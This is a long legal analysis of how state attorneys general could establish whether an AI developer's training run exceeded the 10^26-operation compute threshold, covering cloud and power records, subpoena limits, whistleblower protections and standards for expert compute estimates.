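More recent figures show that the split between research and serving customers also varies. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

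At 40 percent utilization, a run needs about 70 million GPU-hours to reach the threshold, or 32 percent of the hypothetical bill. If the final run took OpenAI's 9.6 percent share, it would come to only 3.0 × 10^25 operations, and at MiniMax's share it would come to 7.0 × 10^25. A developer's lawyers would welcome these figures because both are below the threshold. But the hypothetical developer's own figures put its pretraining run at 33 percent of the bill. An average from other companies would be misleading here, so the state needs to know how this developer divided its chips between that run and other work.

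An expert also can't apply one utilization rate to the whole bill. Denain and Wu warn that chips are less busy during experiments than during final runs, because engineers stop to fix bugs and wait between jobs. They also assume lower rates for reinforcement learning, and one of their ranges is 5 to 20 percent. At 10 percent, the hypothetical developer's 1.0 × 10^25 operations of post-training would take 28 million GPU-hours. An expert who applied 40 percent to those hours would count 4.0 × 10^25 operations, and that error alone would put the model over the threshold.

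### Cloud bills and usage data

A bill in GPU-hours is much better evidence than a bill in dollars. At $2 an hour, the hypothetical year of computing costs $438 million. Denain and Wu assume prices between $1.50 and $3.00, and at those prices the same payment would buy between 146 million and 292 million GPU-hours. A customer may also pay for chips that sit idle. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes cloud commitments that would reduce Anthropic's margins if customer demand slowed.

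A low total of GPU-hours can be more conclusive than a high one, because it can rule out that a developer crossed the threshold. Even at the H100's full 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 14 million GPU-hours, so a developer that used fewer could not have done that much training itself. If the records also proved that it trained in 16-bit format, the minimum would rise to 28 million GPU-hours.

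The total has to include every supplier, every year of training, and any chips the developer owned. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and uses its own software to assign work to four families of chips. Amazon's bill alone would therefore be weak evidence of how much computing Anthropic used. If a developer builds on another company's published model, the earlier training will not appear on the developer's bills, although the state may argue that it counts toward the threshold.

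Cloud providers also have data on what their customers' chips were doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, argues that providers can use non-confidential information, which they largely already have, to identify the type of work, such as large-scale training or serving users, and how much computing it used. For the hypothetical developer, this could separate the 72 million GPU-hours from the other 147 million.

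The provider might still struggle to tell one model's training from another's. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a Shanghai AI Lab data set of 880,000 jobs from six months of 2023, which included pretraining, fine-tuning and serving. Only the developer may know which jobs contributed to which model.

### Chips, export papers and leases

Delivery records are most useful for their dates. If they show that half of the 25,000 chips arrived 60 days into the 120-day run, the run's ceiling in 16-bit format would drop by a quarter, from 2.56 × 10^26 operations to 1.92 × 10^26. Crossing the threshold would then take 52 percent utilization instead of 39 percent, and an expert for the state would have trouble defending a figure that high without logs.

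Chipmakers often don't know who uses their chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so the buyer in a chipmaker's records would usually be a cloud company. Knowing who owns a data center may not identify the user either. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so any of the three could have used chips delivered to one of its sites.

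Export-control paperwork matters mainly if the developer trained abroad, because a sale within the United States needs no export license. An application to send chips to a foreign data center would normally identify the destination and intended user. Federal law restricts what the Commerce Department can disclose from such applications, so a state would do better to ask the exporter for its copy.

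A lease shows how much space and power a developer reserved and when, but not how much it used. Forlini reports that Anthropic has been signing data center leases since about the end of September 2026, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and that partners secure the land and electricity and manage the sites. In such arrangements, the landlord and the electric utility may hold records that no cloud provider has.

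### Electricity, permits and satellite images

Estimating a site's computing power from its electricity use requires knowing which chips it runs. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that computing power equal to one H100 took about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 but 1.1 kilowatts two years later, as newer chips did more work for the same power. A site that draws 39 megawatts could therefore have the computing power of 20,000 to 36,000 H100s.

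The pattern of electricity use can sometimes reveal more than the total. Training repeats the same steps many times, so a site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm, which a monthly utility bill would not record. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a single meter would record if one dominant training run shared a site with smaller runs and fine-tuning jobs. It compares that with the same site serving users in place of the dominant run. The smaller jobs make detection harder because their own rhythms fall in the same frequency range.

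Measurements at the chip are more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) placed a current probe on one Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw ten million times a second. The method distinguished training from serving users and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on previously unseen models. It probably wouldn't help an attorney general, though, because training usually ends before an investigation starts, and nobody will have had a probe on the chips. It also doesn't identify which model a chip was training.

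Permits and satellite images mostly show when a site could have opened and roughly how large it is. Epoch AI uses permit data to help track the computing power, electricity use and construction of large data centers. It relied partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Those ranges give a total of 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours.

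At 40 percent utilization, even the low figure comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. Yet Epoch AI's own estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is 6.4 × 10^25, well below it. Both figures could be right if utilization was about 21 percent or some of the chips were doing other work, but an outsider can't tell. A state that relied on the satellite images alone would have concluded that GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold, contrary to Epoch AI's estimate.

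### Securities filings

Securities filings are easy to get, and companies can face liability for errors in them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. Such filings are better evidence of revenue than of compute. Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Forlini, far above the $500 million revenue threshold.

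Total spending cannot prove how much compute a company as large as Anthropic used for any one model. At $2 a GPU-hour, a run that just reaches the threshold costs about $140 million, or 1.6 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in half a year. That spending could have included many such runs or none.

A filing is more useful for showing that a smaller developer stayed below the threshold. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research computing over a year. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent utilization, near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume, that would buy about 8.8 × 10^25 operations. MiniMax spread the budget over several models and many experiments, so it is unlikely that any one model came near the threshold. An investigator still has to check what a reported figure covers. Z.ai's disclosed $216 million, for example, includes fees to outside computing suppliers but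 leaves out the cost of its own hardware.

### Getting records from suppliers

The attorney general can also use the office's general subpoena power on suppliers, since the recipient of a subpoena doesn't have to be a suspect. California can subpoena the large cloud companies and Nvidia because they all do business there. Courts in New York and Illinois would also need jurisdiction over a supplier to enforce a subpoena against it.

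A landlord or electric utility that operates only in Texas would be harder for another state's attorney general to reach. Most states have adopted a uniform act that lets a court clerk issue a local subpoena based on one from a court in another state. An attorney general who has not yet sued may be unable to use this procedure, because the act covers subpoenas issued under a court's authority. That attorney general could still ask the company to provide the records voluntarily, seek help from the Texas attorney general, or wait until after filing suit.

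**The Stored Communications Act** is another obstacle to obtaining cloud records. Congress passed it in 1986 to protect information that people entrust to communications and computing companies. It covers any "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* describes as computer storage or processing offered to the public. Renting out AI chips appears to fit that description. A data center built for a single tenant might not, since the owner could argue that it offers nothing to the public. The definition does not cover chipmakers, landlords and utilities when they act only in those roles.

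Section 2702 of the U.S. Code (2010) bars a covered provider from voluntarily giving customer records to any government agency, including state agencies. The main exceptions are the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and disclosures the provider needs to make to deliver its service or protect its own rights. The same section allows a provider to give the records to anyone outside government. A provider could therefore lawfully give a researcher a usage report that it could not volunteer to the attorney general, although the customer's contract would probably forbid the disclosure.

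Section 2703, in U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out what a government can demand. With an administrative subpoena and no court order, a state can get the following:

- the customer's name, address and account numbers;
- records of "session times and durations";
- the length of service and the "types of service utilized";
- the means and source of payment, such as a bank account number.

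The list doesn't mention chip counts, utilization or even the amount of the bill. A state could argue that "types of service" includes the kind and number of chips, and that a GPU-hour log is a record of session times. The provider would reply that Congress meant telephone calls and logins, because the phrase about sessions appears beside one about telephone connection records. No reported case applies the list to AI training.

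For other customer records, the state needs a warrant, the customer's consent or a special court order. The court order requires "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, and a warrant normally requires evidence of a crime. Because the penalties in the three AI laws are civil, only the customer's consent is likely to work unless the state also has grounds to suspect a crime.

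The act's wording makes an exception for communications that a provider holds only for storage or processing, allowing a state to get their contents with an administrative subpoena if it notifies the customer first. Training logs that the developer saved in the cloud might qualify if a court accepted that they are "communications". The court might still require a warrant, as a federal appeals court did for stored emails in *United States v. Warshak* (2010).

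Filing suit could reduce what the state can get from the provider. The act refers to administrative, grand jury and "trial" subpoenas. In *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), a federal trial court held that a subpoena for pretrial discovery in a civil case was not a trial subpoena. A state should therefore use its investigative subpoena before it sues.

The state's simplest option is to demand the bills and usage reports from the developer, because the act restricts the provider, not its customer. The developer can also sign a consent form letting the state get a matching set from the provider. If the developer refuses, the state can ask a judge to order it to produce the records or give consent.

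In the meantime, the state can ask the provider to preserve the records, which requires no court order. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, or 180 if the state renews the request. New York needed far longer, 17 months, to get an order in *Lab Worq*, so the state should send its subpoenas to the developer and the provider at about the same time as the preservation request.

### Why no government file exists

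Federal officials had begun to build a system that would have collected much of this information. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report large training runs, and required those that acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* used the order as a case study in record-keeping by cloud companies.

The order set its cluster threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which about 101,000 H100s would reach in 16-bit format. The hypothetical developer's 25,000 chips would have been far below that. A cluster too small to meet the cluster threshold can still cross the training threshold if it runs long enough.

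In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. That rule would have revealed little about an American developer. A second proposal, in September, came much closer to what a state needs. It would have required quarterly reports from companies that planned or carried out training runs above 10^26 operations, or that acquired clusters above the order's limit.

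The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the September proposal. The customer-identification proposal also relied on a separate 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks, so it kept part of its legal basis. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to operators of clusters above the same limit of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request.

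The Legislature left these provisions out of SB 53, and neither New York nor Illinois puts similar duties on cluster operators. Even if SB 1047 had become law, a cloud provider could have argued that the Stored Communications Act prevented it from handing over some customer records on a simple request.

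## What can employees disclose, and are they protected?

Suppliers can show how many chips a developer had, but employees can explain how the developer used them. An engineer who worked on the training run knows which logs the company keeps and which jobs trained the model, even if those jobs have vague names in the scheduler. Whoever prepared the company's compute estimate knows what the estimate left out. Other employees may have heard managers discuss at what point to stop training.

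One such fact could decide the hypothetical case. The developer and its chief executive gave figures for the length of the run that differ by 30 days, and an engineer could explain the difference. If the same run continued under a different project name during those days, the total crosses the threshold. If the engineer says that those days were preliminary tests, the state has probably lost its best lead. A remark that managers wanted to stay below the threshold would prove less, but it would suggest that someone was tracking how much compute had been used.

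### SB 53's protection for safety staff

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. In AGORA's copy, they protect a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to stop covered employees from disclosing either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, and may not punish them for doing so.

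A tip about compute will usually fall into the second category, so the employee has to connect the compute count to a breach, such as releasing the model without a transparency report. If a company with less than $500 million in revenue has used the model only internally, there may be no breach to report.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation, and that belief can turn out to be wrong. An engineer who arrives at 1.02 × 10^26 operations by counting synthetic data is relying on a defensible reading of an unclear statute, even if a court later excludes that data. A guess based only on the size of the cluster would be much weaker grounds for the belief.

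The employee can take the information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Covered employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

An employee needs only good faith to use that internal channel but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. Someone who reports a sincere hunch and is then identified by the company may therefore have no claim under SB 53. The act also gives no explicit protection to an employee who goes to the press.

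The ban on silencing contracts addresses a real practice. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Under the ban, a frontier developer could not enforce such an agreement to stop a covered employee from reporting a violation to the attorney general.

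An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then meet the clear-and-convincing standard. Before trial, a judge must grant suitable temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke these rules. An appeal does not suspend this relief.

### Engineers and finance staff

The people who know most about compute may not be covered employees. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone with information-security duties, or narrowly, to include only staff who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer who runs the clusters might qualify under the broad reading, especially if the job includes protecting the model's weights. A finance employee who pays the cloud bills probably wouldn't qualify under either reading.

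Those employees can use section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects any employee who gives a government agency information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of a state or federal statute. The employee can recover a penalty of up to $10,000 from the employer, along with other remedies. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites a 2022 California Supreme Court decision confirming that section 1102.6 sets the burden of proof in these suits. That section shifts the burden to the employer in much the same way as SB 53. As written, these laws therefore protect a finance employee who reports a missing transparency report almost as well as they protect a safety researcher.

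Section 1102.5 and SB 53's own section differ most on trade secrets. Subdivision (g) removes section 1102.5's protection when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade-secret information, while SB 53's section has no such exception. A developer would call parameter and token counts trade secrets. A cluster engineer who sends the attorney general the model's parameter count could therefore lose protection that a safety researcher would keep after sending the same number.

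Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state, or local official, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. But it doesn't bar the company from firing someone for the disclosure, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files that the person had no right to open.

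The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The employee invoked the immunity, but a federal trial court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified.

An employee outside the safety team therefore has good reason to leave the figures out of a tip. The employee could name the model, say that it crossed the threshold and that the company published no report, and identify the logs that would prove it. The state can then subpoena the figures.

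LawAI reads both SB 53 and section 1102.5 as covering only employees, which leaves contractors less protected. However, a contractor who works full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and every employee. Legislators narrowed the protection to covered employees in early September 2025, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. An analysis for the California Legislature also lists the removal of contractors among the late changes. An expert group that Governor Newsom convened had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

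Two early supporters objected to the result. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough to report.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, answered that wider coverage would have let more people use the protections unfairly against companies, and that Encode took the laboratories' worries about trade secrets seriously. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, defended the act as a bold step because it protects reports of dangers that may not be illegal.

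Rosenberg's objection matters little for compute because the high bar for catastrophic risk applies only to reports of danger. A covered employee can report a missing document without predicting any harm. The narrower definition of a covered employee matters more. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets is understandable, but a confidential report to the attorney general exposes a company far less than a public one, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. The Legislature could have relied on that confidentiality to address the concern while still protecting the engineers who keep the logs.

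### When the developer denies being covered

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code restricts only a "frontier developer", and it uses the definition of that term in SB 53's main definitions. A company that claims to be below the threshold can therefore argue that the section never applied to it. A safety researcher whom it fired would have to prove in a private lawsuit that the company crossed the threshold, which is what the attorney general is also trying to prove.

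Under the text of SB 53, reasonable cause to believe the company was above the threshold does not appear to be enough to protect the researcher. The ban applies to an actual frontier developer, and "reasonable cause" describes the employee's belief about what the information discloses. The researcher could sensibly argue from the act's purpose that a reasonable belief about the threshold should be enough. Otherwise the protection would depend on a fact the developer controls, and SB 53 requires courts to read the act liberally.

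The problem may be less serious when the researcher asks for temporary relief at the start of a case, because they have to show only reasonable cause. Section 1102.5 addresses the problem better, because it binds every employer regardless of compute. If the researcher reasonably believed that the company had broken SB 53, a later finding that it used only 9.4 × 10^25 operations shouldn't defeat the claim. The trade-secret exception would still apply, so even a safety researcher should be careful about sending figures to the state if the company disputes coverage.

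Few companies were undisputedly covered when SB 53 took effect. In January 2026, LawAI listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers.

### New York and Illinois

The rewritten RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the New York State Senate's text preserves rights under other laws. The main one is section 740 of the Labor Law, which in some ways is better for a tip about training compute than California's rules are. According to FindLaw's copy, it covers former employees and individual contractors, applies to any employer, and has no exception for trade secrets. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful violations, punitive damages.

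Before going to a public body, though, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The employee can skip this step if they reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. This exception could matter because the AI laws don't require a developer to keep its training logs. Section 740 also has no clear-and-convincing rule like California's, and a court can order an employee who sues without any basis to pay the employer's legal fees.

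Illinois protects employees through two laws. Section 20 of the state's AI act copies most of SB 53's language, including "covered employee", but leaves out the burden shift and attorney's fees. It also raises the same problem when a developer denies coverage. The AI act creates no private right to sue, so an employee would rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which binds employers generally.

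Legislators added a clause to that older act that forbids retaliation for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law. The clause doesn't say who must receive the disclosure, so it could protect an employee who talks to a journalist. An employer might reply that "any violation" means an actual violation, which would reopen the dispute over whether the developer crossed the compute threshold. An employee who reports to a government agency can avoid that argument, because another clause protects such reports if the employee believes in good faith that the employer broke the law.

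| Law | Who it protects | Only at frontier developers? | Trade-secret exception in the section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 | Covered employees | Yes | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Yes |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | No | No |
| Illinois AI act, section 20 | Covered employees | Yes | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15 | Employees | No | No |

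The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from the state's public-records law, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the reference, or the state could rely on another exemption, but an employee deciding whether to report might want more certainty.

Connecticut has adopted protections modeled on California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

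### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it was still pending in August 2026. The bill would protect contractors and former employees, stop companies from using nondisclosure agreements against people who make protected reports, and give successful claimants double back pay.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do much less for someone reporting a breach of a state AI law. Its category for legal violations covers only federal law, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. They recommend adding state AI laws to that category and adding state attorneys general to the officials who can receive a protected report. Without those changes, an engineer who tells California's attorney general about a missing transparency report would still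 depend on state law for protection.

### From a tip to evidence

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an attorney general has already received a tip about compute. From 1 January 2027, the California attorney general must publish yearly summaries of covered employees' reports, but only anonymized and aggregated ones. The best-known public warning from AI insiders, a 2024 open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, dealt with safety risks and confidentiality agreements, not any model's operation count.

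A tip can start an investigation, but it usually can't serve as evidence in court. If an engineer tells an investigator that a training run lasted 150 days, that statement is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. The engineer will normally have to testify, which ends any anonymity, and can testify only from personal knowledge. A finance employee, for example, can describe the bills but probably not how fully the chips were used.

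Colleagues' statements are harder to use as evidence. New York and Illinois generally allow an employee's statement as evidence against the company if it concerned the employee's work and was made while they still worked there. California generally requires that the company authorized the employee to speak for it, so a chief technology officer's statement that "we went over" would have a much better chance of being admitted there than a junior engineer's.

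Automatic logs largely avoid the hearsay problem. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about red-light cameras, the California Supreme Court held that machine-generated data are not hearsay, because no person made the statement. If an engineer typed a spreadsheet, however, the state would have to show that it was a routine business record or find another hearsay exception.

The state must also authenticate any log or spreadsheet, which means showing that it is what the state claims. A screenshot without dates or file information is easy to challenge. The company will find it much harder to dispute the authenticity of a copy it produced itself in response to a subpoena, so an employee's copy is most useful when the original has disappeared.

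Privileged documents can damage the state's case. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2011), a California executive who was suing his former employer gave his lawyers privileged company documents, and the courts disqualified the law firm for how it had used them. A developer could seek the same remedy against state lawyers who studied a legal memo about the threshold, so they should stop reading such a memo as soon as they see that it is privileged.

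A state may be able to use documents that an employee took without permission. The US Supreme Court held in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921) that the government could use papers that private individuals had stolen, because no official had taken part in the theft. But if an investigator asks an employee to copy more files, the company can argue that the employee was acting for the state and that the copying was an illegal search.

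## How would a court judge a disputed estimate?

Suppose the attorney general's expert estimates from the state's logs, bills and witness testimony that training took 1.03 × 10^26 operations, and the developer's expert estimates 8.5 × 10^25. The AI laws have no rule for choosing between the two estimates, so a judge would have to rely on general rules of evidence and on cases about other subjects, such as dental implants, unpaid wages and unreported income.

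### Burden and standard of proof

In California, a party must prove each fact essential to its claim (California Legislature, *Evidence Code Section 500*, 1965), so the attorney general must prove the compute total. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence unless another law provides otherwise (*Evidence Code section 115*, 1965). SB 53 sets no standard for penalties, so the default applies. A developer could argue for a higher standard because another penalty statute, the California Legislature's *Financial Code section 5310*, expressly names a preponderance and SB 53 does not. But under section 115, a higher standard needs a source in law, while a preponderance applies by default.

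Cases under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful business practices, support the same conclusion. In *P. v. First Fed. Credit Corp* (2002), a case about a lender that misled borrowers, the California Court of Appeal said that the "usual preponderance" is enough to prove a violation. A large sum doesn't raise the standard. A California Superior Court judge applied the same standard when ordering Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh.

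The New York and Illinois laws don't state a standard of proof either. Courts in both states normally require a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases, which Illinois judges explain to juries as "more probably true than not true". New York requires clear and convincing evidence for some claims, including common-law fraud. A developer accused of making a false statement might ask for that higher standard, but a charge of failing to publish a report involves no fraud.

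Once the state has proved a violation, the burden of proof can move to the defendant, but only on the size of the penalty. In *First Federal*, the lender had to show that it couldn't afford to pay. The court also cited a 1979 pollution case in which San Francisco had to justify a penalty below the maximum after the state had proved the discharge. The court in that earlier case remarked that California courts shift the burden in exceptional cases where public policy requires it. An attorney general could quote that remark, but it was about environmental damage that nobody could quantify, whereas the operations used to train a model can be counted.

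The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the state's new AI office hold a hearing and fine a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day it operates without a disclosure statement. Illinois has the same daily penalty. The New York office would still have to find that the developer crossed the threshold, but a court reviewing that finding would normally ask only whether substantial evidence supported it. That test is easier for the state to meet than proving the compute total from scratch.

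It is unclear whether a judge or a jury would decide a California case. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law or the false advertising law. According to At the Lectern's *No jury trial right in government's consumer protection action for civil penalties* (2020), the state constitution guarantees a jury only for "legal" claims of the kind that juries heard in 1850, and the court considered these penalty actions equitable. The court limited its ruling to those two statutes, according to the law firm Pillsbury. SB 53's penalty section authorizes only monetary penalties, so a developer would have a better argument for a jury than Johnson & Johnson had.

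### Which estimates can an expert present?

The leading California case on expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*. Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, earned a profit of $101,000 in 1998. It sued the university over a botched clinical trial, and its expert projected lost profits by comparing Sargon with six of the industry's largest companies. He planned to offer the jury four market shares, from 3.75 to 20 percent, and have it choose one according to how innovative it thought Sargon was. The trial judge refused to let him testify.

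The California Supreme Court (2012) upheld that decision. It said that a judge must exclude an expert opinion that is speculative, relies on the wrong type of material, or isn't supported by the material it relies on. It also said that judges may not pick the better of two competing experts or settle scientific controversies, and that an expert doesn't need to be absolutely certain.

An estimate built from logs should pass this test easily, because the expert takes the inputs from the developer's own records and does arithmetic that engineers use in their ordinary work. The developer can dispute individual inputs, for example by arguing that some jobs belonged to another model. Those disputes affect how much weight the estimate deserves, but they don't usually make it inadmissible.

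The reliability of an estimate depends on the support for its assumptions. The figure of 1.03 × 10^26 assumes that 25,000 chips ran for 120 days at 40 percent utilization. If the developer achieved 40 percent on an earlier run with the same chips and a similar design, the expert has a reasonable basis for using it. If the expert only presents the typical range of 20 to 60 percent and invites the judge to choose, the method looks much like the one in *Sargon*, because the judge has no evidence for picking one value over another.

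Circular reasoning would be another problem. Sargon's expert treated companies as innovative because they were successful, then cited their innovation to explain their success. A compute expert would make a similar mistake if they inferred high utilization from a model's test scores and then used the resulting compute estimate to explain those scores.

The California Supreme Court also agreed with an earlier decision that the same material can reasonably support one opinion but not another. Epoch AI's estimates, for instance, may be good enough to show that one model took far more compute than another, but they would be a poor basis for testimony that a model crossed the threshold by 3 percent. The court quoted a federal judge's warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness", and an expert who reports 1.03 × 10^26 operations without an error range would be open to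 that criticism.

New York and Illinois use a different test, which requires a new scientific method to have gained general acceptance in its field. The Daily Journal traces this test to *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 federal decision. Federal courts have since abandoned the test, but a penalty suit will probably stay in state court. A state isn't a citizen of any state, so a defendant can't remove the case to federal court on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states. California also keeps a general-acceptance test for new scientific techniques, alongside *Sargon*.

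A developer would probably quote Heim and Koessler's statement that there is no standardized method for calculating training compute. However, they also call the calculation relatively simple and cheap, and recommend an existing method. Under *Frye*, specialists must accept a method, but they need not agree on every detail. Developers, regulators and independent researchers all use the two basic formulas, so both should meet this standard. Inferring compute from benchmark scores is more vulnerable to challenge, because the technique is newer and its average error is a factor of 2.2.

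Passing *Frye* doesn't guarantee that the inputs are sound. In *Donaldson v. Central Illinois Public Service Co.* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to add a separate reliability test to *Frye*, so a developer there would have to challenge a doubtful utilization figure mainly through cross-examination or by arguing that it lacks a factual foundation. New York's highest court examined the inputs more closely in *Parker v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (2006), in which a gas station worker attributed his leukemia to benzene. The court said that a plaintiff doesn't always need an exact measure of exposure, but it rejected experts who had described the worker's exposure only in general terms. By analogy, New York's attorney general could rely on an approximate operation count, but not on a general description such as "an enormous cluster running for months".

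### What do error bars do?

Errors in a compute estimate tend to multiply. If true utilization was 10 percent higher than the expert assumed, the total is 10 percent higher too. A convenient way to model this is to assume that the error is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true total follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of the estimate. The expert describes the width of the curve with a factor. A one-standard-deviation factor of 1.3 means about a 68 percent chance that the true total lies between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3. The chance that the model crossed the threshold is then

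**probability = Φ( ln(estimate ÷ 10^26) ÷ ln(factor) )**

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For 1.03 × 10^26 and a factor of 1.3, the calculation is 0.030 ÷ 0.262, or about 0.11, and 54 percent of the curve lies below that value.

| Estimate | One-standard-deviation factor | Range with about a 68% chance | Chance of being above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.3 | 7.9 × 10^25 to 1.34 × 10^26 | 54% |
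| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 8.0 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 | 67% |
| 1.06 × 10^26 | 1.05 | 1.01 × 10^26 to 1.11 × 10^26 | 88% |
| 3 × 10^26 | 2 | 1.5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 | 94% |

The factor of 1.3 is realistic for the hypothetical run when nobody has the logs, because it corresponds to utilization between about 31 and 52 percent. The 88 percent row shows the effect of good logs. If the state can use them to prove that the run lasted 150 days at 33 percent utilization, with an error of about 5 percent, it has a strong case even though the total is just 6 percent above the threshold.

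In this model, a wider error range moves the probability closer to 50 percent but never past it. A developer therefore can't defeat an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 just by showing that it could be off by 30 percent. The European Commission's 30 percent allowance doesn't help the developer much either, because it sets how accurate companies' reports must be and is unrelated to an American burden of proof.

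The center of the curve matters more, and experts may disagree about whether an "estimate" is a median or a mean. The formula treats 1.03 × 10^26 as the median, so the true total is equally likely to be higher or lower. An expert who runs thousands of simulations and averages the results will report the mean, which is higher than the median on a log-normal curve. If 1.03 × 10^26 is the mean and the factor is still 1.3, the median is about 9.95 × 10^25 and the chance of a crossing is 49 percent, which is not enough to win. A lawyer could bring this out by asking the expert which kind of average the estimate is.

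The formula also leaves out all the other evidence in the case. A board paper approving a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations should raise the probability that the developer crossed the threshold, and evidence that engineers tracked the total daily and had orders to stop at 9.5 × 10^25 should lower it.

### Why 54 percent might still lose

Taken literally, "more likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent. Courts and scholars have argued for decades about whether a statistic alone can meet that standard.

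In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked vehicle at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a license to run a bus line on that street. Massachusetts's highest court ruled against her, saying that the odds might somewhat favor her account but that this wasn't enough. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later gave a starker example. If 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 paid, there is a 50.1 percent chance that a spectator picked at random didn't pay. Most people think the organizer should still lose a suit against that spectator, because the organizer has no evidence of what that particular person did.

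California's definition of the burden of proof gives this view some support, because Section 115 refers to "a requisite degree of belief" in the mind of the judge or jury. A judge can accept that the odds are 54 to 46 without believing that the developer crossed the threshold.

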